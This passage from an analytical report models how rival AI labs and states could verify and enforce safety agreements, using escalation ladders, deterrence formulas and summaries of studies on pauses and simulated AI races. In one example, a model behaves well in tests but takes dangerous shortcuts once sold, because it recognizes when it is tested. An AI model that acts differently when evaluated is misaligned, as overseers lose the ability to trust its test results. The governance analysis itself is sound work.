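| **Independent finding** | A second suspicious result, or a breach that a test can't settle | The evaluator rules within 30 days | Access to A's records, and a report to both chief executives | A verdict of no violation |
| **Suspension of one kind of access** | A verdict of violation, or A's refusal to cooperate with the evaluator | Starts within 5 days | A loses early access to B's unreleased models for five quarters, while B keeps its access to A's | Automatic return after five quarters without another violation |
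| **Exit with notice** | A second verdict within two years, or A's refusal to accept the suspension | 90 days' notice | All future testing | A new application after a year, starting with released models |

A dispute that goes as far as a suspension takes at most 56 days, so it would normally end before the next quarterly round does. During the 90 days' notice before a lab leaves, both labs must still report any dangerous faults they have already found, because a lab might be especially tempted to withhold a warning during an angry exit.

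The suspension lasts five quarters because most violations will not lead to suspension. Suppose a violation raises an alarm half the time, the repeat test confirms half of those alarms, and the evaluator proves four out of five confirmed cases. Then only 20% of violations lead to suspension. If A loses 3 per quarter while suspended, as it does when it complies alone in the running example, four quarters are too few to deter a violation that gains it 2 at δ = 0.9, and five are just enough. A would accept a suspension of up to ten quarters rather than leave.

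Responding in steps rarely harms honest labs. If each of the two tests wrongly indicates a violation 10% of the time, and the evaluator wrongly confirms 5% of the cases it gets, an honest lab faces a false suspension about once in 2,000 quarters. It then keeps almost the whole payoff of 3, before subtracting the cost of the queries and tests, whereas mutual suspension after every alarm allows at most 2.5. If the same quirk of A's model makes both tests wrong, false suspensions become ten times as frequent, but still occur only once in 50 years.

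### An honest mistake, a disputed result and deliberate copying

In the earlier case, A's engineers connect B's testers to the wrong version of a model. B's results look strangely clean, so B sends a private query. A checks its logs, admits the error and supplies the right version, and the matter ends once B has rerun its tests. B doesn't need to know whether the mistake was honest, because the correction takes away anything A could have gained from it. A mild first step is safest for violations like this one, which the labs can fully undo.

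A disputed result is harder to handle. Suppose B finds that A's model behaves well in tests, then buys access as a customer after the release and sees it take dangerous shortcuts. A replies that it supplied the same model both times. B repeats the tests with new questions and finds the same difference between test and customer behavior, but this is weak evidence of a swap if the model recognizes tests. The evaluator can compare hashes of the model B tested and the one A sold, and check the settings and filters around each. If everything matches, the evaluator finds no violation, and both labs have learned that the model behaves differently when it notices a test.

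The labs need to agree in advance on what happens if the evaluator can't decide, perhaps because A kept no record of its settings. They could close the case without a penalty the first time and require A to keep such records from then on. If A had the records but refused to show them, that would count as a refusal to cooperate under the ladder, so A could not avoid a verdict by hiding the evidence.

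In the last case, A uses its test access to copy B's model. B's logs show that A sent 9,500 queries, just under the cap of 10,000, and used a third of them to request solutions to hard programming problems, which the agreement doesn't cover. A private query from B could give A time to delete the evidence, so the contract should oblige A to preserve its records once it receives one and let B freeze the test account for a few days. A repeat test wouldn't show whether A copied the model, so the case should go straight to the evaluator, who can check whether B's outputs appear in A's training data.

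Some violations may be too large for any gradual reply, even after a correct verdict, because A keeps what it has learned. Under the ladder, A can lose at most the agreement, which at δ = 0.9 is worth 18 at the time of the violation. With a 20% chance of a verdict, the ladder can't deter a gain above 3.6, and even certain detection can't deter one above 18. The labs can raise these limits by adding court-enforceable damages, or they can give less access in the first place.

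### Staying just below each threshold

A cheat can also use a published ladder to work out how much it can get away with. A could answer every query on the last day allowed, send 9,999 queries when the cap is 10,000, and supply a doctored model whenever its record is clean, then apologize if B notices. B would never have grounds for more than a query or a repeat test.

A ladder that only counts alarms is vulnerable to this. Suppose the first alarm brings only a warning, the next brings a penalty, and the count then starts again. A lab with a clean record risks only a warning when it cheats, so the penalty must be large enough that the lab also wants to avoid the warning. At δ = 0.9, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the penalty must be about 15.6, compared with 5 if the labs punished every alarm. Honest labs then lose about 0.78 per quarter to false alarms instead of 0.5. The warning step makes honest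 labs worse off here, unless the labs use it to find out what happened.

The shared record of queries can limit repeated small breaches. The labs might agree that after three corrected errors within two years, the next one goes directly to the evaluator, even if all three had good explanations. An honest but accident-prone lab would face more investigations, but it could avoid them by improving its procedures. The labs could also have the evaluator secretly choose the number of errors allowed, at random between two and four. A lab then couldn't know which error would bring an investigation, much as it can't predict which violations a partner using generous tit for tat will overlook.

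INPO avoids much of this problem by judging a plant as a whole. Its reports are not checklists, and it discourages operators from treating safety as one. Utilities accept this discretion partly because INPO has earned a reputation for fairness over decades. Two labs that distrust each other would probably want clear rules at first, even though these are easier to game. They could give the evaluator more discretion after it had handled a few disputes well.

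B should also send a query about each small breach, even when it doesn't intend to ask for a penalty. American silence about earlier Soviet radars may have encouraged the Soviets to build the one at Krasnoyarsk. Sending a query takes B very little effort, and it stops A from claiming later that B had accepted the practice.

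## When one violation could decide the race

The responses described so far depend on the injured lab's ability to hurt the violator later. A lab that cheated its way to a decisive lead would have much less to fear. Its model might be so far ahead that customers and engineers left its rivals, or it might speed up the lab's research until nobody could catch up. The worry is greater between states, because a lead in AI could also become a military lead.

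### How likely a decisive win can be

Let g be what a violator gains at once, L what it loses later if its rival punishes it, and Z the value of winning the race, compared with continued cooperation. Let q be the chance that the violation decides the race before anyone responds. A violator that wins collects Z and escapes punishment, so deterrence requires

(1 − q)L ≥ g + qZ, or q ≤ (L − g) / (L + Z).

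In the two-lab example at a discount factor of 0.9, g is 2 and L is 18. If winning is worth 50, q must be at most about 0.24. If winning is worth 500, the limit drops to 0.03. If winning is worth 50 but the rival notices only half of the violations that fail to win, the limit drops from 0.24 to 0.12.

Patience helps less here than in an ordinary repeated game, because a patient lab cares more about both the future cooperation it could lose and a prize that pays off in every later quarter. A prize worth 50 at δ = 0.9 pays about 5.6 per quarter, while a punished violator loses 2 per quarter. Even as δ approaches 1, deterrence fails if q is above 2 / (2 + 5.6), or about 0.26.

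The chance of a decisive win, q, depends largely on how long the rival takes to respond. If a secret program has a 5% chance each month of producing a decisive lead, the rival has about five months to respond before q passes 0.24. At 10% a month, the rival has about two and a half months, so a quarterly test could come too late.

### When both sides know which round is last

A race may also have a recognizable end. If both labs believe the models due in two years will decide the winner, they know which quarter is the last, and expecting each other to cheat in that quarter can undermine cooperation from the start.

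The end of the race would be a problem even for labs that didn't reason so far ahead. Suppose B would comply until the last quarter as long as A did. If q is 0.1 and the prize is 50, A is deterred only if it stands to lose at least 7.8 by cheating. That takes six more quarters of cooperation, so A cheats when five or fewer are left.

Cooperation can survive even when both sides know which round is last. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that a little doubt about the partner can be enough to sustain it. If A thinks B might be committed to tit for tat, A benefits from complying until near the end, and a calculating B benefits from keeping A uncertain. In the assurance game, a side that expects its partner to comply does best by complying too, even in the last round.

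Reasoning backward can even restrain a race. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance a technology until they choose to stop for good. Going further raises the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. At some level of technology, each firm prefers to stop if its rival stops too. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, it can safely stop at that level, knowing that its rival will then want to do the same, so neither firm goes past that level in any equilibrium. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, racing until disaster also becomes an equilibrium.

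### How long a pause between two countries could last

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed that the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, then pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long such a pause could hold if either country could secretly break it. In the main example, one country leads by six months, and the two plan a 36-month pause. Both stop research that would make AI more capable but continue safety research.

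| Outcome for a country | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **It advances secretly and the other responds too late** | 20% | 3.2 |
| **Both pause** | 10% | 2.5 |
| **Both race** | 40% | 1.0 |
| **It waits while the other advances** | 20% | 0.6 |

Gan builds these payoffs from a few assumed values. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control of the technology is worth another 4, which the countries share equally unless one breaks out. Developing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The payoffs are ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma.

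A country that breaks the pause gains 0.7 if it succeeds. If inspectors catch it in time, the other country restarts its own program and the violator loses 1.5. This is the formula above with g = 0, Z = 0.7 and L = 1.5, so deterrence works as long as a secret advance succeeds at most 68% of the time. This limit is much higher than 24% because Gan's prize is small compared with the loss.

Monitoring costs money, and better monitoring costs more. If inspectors would discover a secret program at an average rate of m times a month, each country pays 27m. Let w be the response window, the number of months in which a discovery would still be useful. Inspectors miss the program for that long with probability e^(−mw), so deterrence requires m to be at least 0.383 / w. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. An agreement is therefore possible only if

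0.383 / w ≤ 1.5 / 27,

which means that w must be at least 6.89 months.

If the follower began a secret program at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to overtake the leader. That is twice its six-month lag, because most of its progress comes from learning the leader's ideas, and fewer are left to learn as it gets closer. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes their computing power doubles every six months, so a secret program that starts later can close the same gap faster.

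| Month of the pause | Response window | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring | Can cooperation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 12.0 months | 1.64 | Yes |
| **12** | 8.6 months | 1.30 | Yes |
| **18** | 7.1 months | 1.04 | Yes |
| **24** | 5.7 months | 0.70 | No, because racing pays 1.00 |

In the model, the two countries can sustain cooperation through month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter a secret advance, but it would cost more than either country gains from the agreement. Even before month 18.9, racing by both countries is also an equilibrium, so cooperation is possible but not guaranteed.

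The countries can extend this period by committing to the same safety research and verifying that both do it. Gan estimates that this would cut the risk of catastrophe during a joint pause by about a third. In the example, that reduction raises the value of cooperating to 2.6 and makes cooperation supportable through month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the period through month 31.8. The model stops applying then, though cooperation does not fail, because so little of the pause remains that the leader's planned restart would come before the follower could overtake it. Doubling the cost of monitoring rules out an agreement from the start.

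### How much the dates depend on the assumptions

Gan's explanation for the shrinking window is more convincing than any of these dates. The payoffs and the monitoring cost are illustrative, and Gan writes that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. The follower's lag and catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumes a 12-month window for the leader's own secret advance. If that window also shrinks as computing power grows, the last date can come as early as month 12.4.

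The main example also assumes milder risks than the scenario behind it, in which an unrestrained race between the countries has an 80% chance of catastrophe. At that risk, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to respond isn't credible. Cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4, after safety research has made a race less dangerous. In a variant where a race carries a 28% risk, the countries gain so little by cooperating that the agreement hardly lasts beyond the first day.

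The model also leaves out false alarms, which would make monitoring more burdensome for honest countries. It accounts for the resources monitoring requires but not the risk that inspectors learn secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. In the model, the follower wins once it passes the frozen leader. In Gan's simulation, a leader that waited until its planned restart would still reach the most advanced AI first, so passing it would decide the race only if a temporary lead were enough to win.

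Closely matched rivals have less time. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for an agreement at the baseline cost. This is a problem for labs, which are often only a few months apart. Countries could gain time by freezing their chip purchases, but they would also give up the growth in ordinary AI services that those chips would support.

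### Whether companies could hold back without a government

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two profit-seeking companies that can each develop AI at any speed up to some maximum. Safety, meaning how capable AI can become without danger, advances more slowly than that maximum. Once the leading company's technology passes the safe level, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits.

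Suppose a company's profit grows at a rate of 2 when it develops at full speed and falls at a rate of 1 when its rival does. Safety advances at half of full speed, and the rate of disaster is constant whenever technology is above the safe level. Each company's profit grows at a rate of 1 if both race, and at 0.5 with no risk of disaster if both keep pace with safety. They do better by holding back together if the rate of disaster is at least 0.5.

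But if the rival will race anyway, a leader that slows to the pace of safety gives up 1 in profit growth, so it will slow down only if the rate of disaster is above 1. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and restraint are both equilibria. The companies can sustain restraint in that range with a trigger strategy, keeping pace with safety until either speeds up and then racing for good.

The higher the rate of disaster, the longer progress can stay hidden before restraint breaks down. With a discount rate of 3, which the paper also uses, lowering the rate of disaster from 0.9 to 0.6 shortens that time by about 85%. Restraint is therefore most vulnerable to secrecy when the danger is only just great enough to justify restraint. When the rate of disaster is above the upper cutoff of 1, restraint can survive no matter how long progress stays hidden.

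The argument depends on several assumptions that may not hold for AI labs:

- **Both companies know the risk.** Real labs disagree about it. A lab that put the rate of disaster at 0.3 would see no reason to hold back, even if its rival put it at 2, and the more optimistic lab would then set the pace.
- **Safety advances at a fixed speed.** Labs do much of the research themselves. If a race draws staff and chips away from it, safety advances more slowly, which makes restraint harder to sustain.
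- **A disaster ruins both companies.** This fits a loss of control over AI better than an accident that discredits one lab and sends its customers to the other. On the other hand, a company that also cared about harm to the public would hold back more readily.
- **Nobody ever wins outright.** A leader earns more but the race has no finish. A decisive prize would add qZ to the reward for cheating, and a threat to race later would not deter a company that had already won.

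The last of these matters most for a race that one violation could decide. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competing labs with a prize for arriving early. In the model, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. Under a common rule on research effort, they would take 69 months. Most of the difference comes from the prize, not from each lab's neglect of the danger to others. However, Gan set the strength of the competition so that the labs would race at a speed fixed in advance, so part of this result is built into the model. Each lab also races harder when there are more labs, which weakens the case for extending a two-company result to a whole industry.

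### What people do in a simulated AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some evidence of how people behave under such pressure. Participants recruited online played rival AI companies in pairs; 340 finished, and the main analysis included 338. In each round, a player chose Safe, which advanced their company by one step, or Unsafe, which advanced it by 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so nobody knew which round would be the last.

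The player who had advanced furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

In a nine-round race where the risk of a setback can reach at most 90%, two players who always chose Safe would each get 59 units. If one of them chose Unsafe just once and the other didn't respond, the violator would win with only a 10% risk of a setback and average about 99 units. But if both always chose Unsafe, each would average only 6.8.

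From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

In the main analysis, the best predictor of a player's move was the rival's last move, and players responded to it in a way that resembles tit for tat. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was in an average position, a rival's Unsafe move raised the log-odds of choosing Unsafe by 0.607, enough to turn a 50% chance into about 65%.

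The effect in the paper's title is much weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the log-odds of an Unsafe choice by 0.296, enough to raise a 50% chance to 57%. The result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and was not significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice. The pattern did not hold among players who had just chosen Unsafe. The researchers looked for both effects only after their original predictions had failed, so a new experiment would need to confirm them.

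### How language models play the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the two-player race. Over the first five rounds, the models' average rate of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The rate for people was 56%. People also varied more in how they played. A statistical method sorted the sequences of play into 11 common patterns. People showed all 11, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

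Telling a model to act as a very risk-seeking executive instead of a very cautious one raised its rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Human players' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand, were almost unrelated to how they played.

However, the models may not have understood the game. In a separate check, Pham and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules 97% of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time. The model averages are therefore weak evidence of how companies, or even other AI systems, would behave.

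Both studies leave out most of what a safety agreement would add to a race. The players could not talk, sign a contract, inspect one another or appeal to a regulator. The risk fell only on the winner, whereas a serious AI accident could also harm the loser and the public. Most real races have more than two competitors, and their managers have much more than £2 at stake. The human results are still a reason to respond carefully to a suspected violation, because one Unsafe move tends to be followed by another.

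### Remedies for labs and for states

| Remedy | How it helps | Between labs | Between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Faster detection** | Lowers q | Evaluators inside each lab | Inspectors who count chips and audit data centers |
| **Smaller steps between models** | Lowers q for each violation | A check before each step | The same, but risky if only one country does it |
| **Shared safety research** | Raises the value of cooperating | Joint research on agreed risks | Matched programs that inspectors verify |
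| **Prepared responses** | Makes punishment arrive in time | Contracts and court orders | A paused program that is ready to restart |

Faster detection is the most direct remedy. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators such as METR, working inside a company, could reveal its progress before it releases a model. In their other paper, however, somewhat faster detection can make early restraint harder when firms trust each other only moderately, because each firm loses little by waiting for the other to stop first. Very fast detection solves this by making it safe to stop first.

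Smaller steps reduce how much a lab can gain by cheating before the next check. Suppose a secret jump to the next generation of models would decide the race 30% of the time, too often for the labs to deter it. If they agreed to reach that generation in three equal steps, with a check after each, cheating on one step would decide the race about 11% of the time. The labs would need a common measure of capability, and tests that models can recognize are a weak basis for one.

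A lab or country that holds back alone gains much less. In Gan's simulation of a race between countries, the leader's own limit on monthly risk raised the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%. The limit slowed the leader late in the race, when AI was most dangerous, and gave the follower time to catch up. Labs face a similar problem. The accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for safety audits but sets no penalties or limit on speed. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much by speeding up.

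Shared safety research is the easiest remedy for labs to start with, since it doesn't require access to a rival's unreleased models. But it helps sustain a pause only if it lowers the risk of cooperating more than the risk of racing. In the main example of Gan's pause model, matched research stops when the agreement does. If the research reduced the risk of racing equally, the countries would need a response window of 12.6 months, longer than the 12 they have on the first day. Openly published research could therefore weaken a pause while making a race less deadly. Withholding urgent safety findings to strengthen a pause would do more harm than good, so labs should restrict to compliant partners only the benefits that others can safely do without, such as joint projects and shared computing.

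A prepared response has to be quick and believable. In Gan's model, the last supportable date moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8 if restarting takes one month, and to month 10.9 if it takes two. Only governments can credibly keep a national program in reserve or restrict a rival's supply of chips. Some proposals for restraint between the United States and China go further and rely on threats to sabotage data centers, but no company could lawfully make such threats.

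Labs have a different advantage, which is that a court can punish the winner. If F is the penalty multiplied by the chance of proving the violation, deterrence requires

(1 − q)L + F ≥ g + qZ.

Even if a violation would decide the race half the time, a penalty F of 18 would be enough in the two-lab example. If the injured lab could prove only one violation in four, the penalty would have to be 72, which is more than the prize. A penalty works only while the winner still has to obey the court. States that break a pause face no such authority, so the other states depend much more on responding before the race is over.
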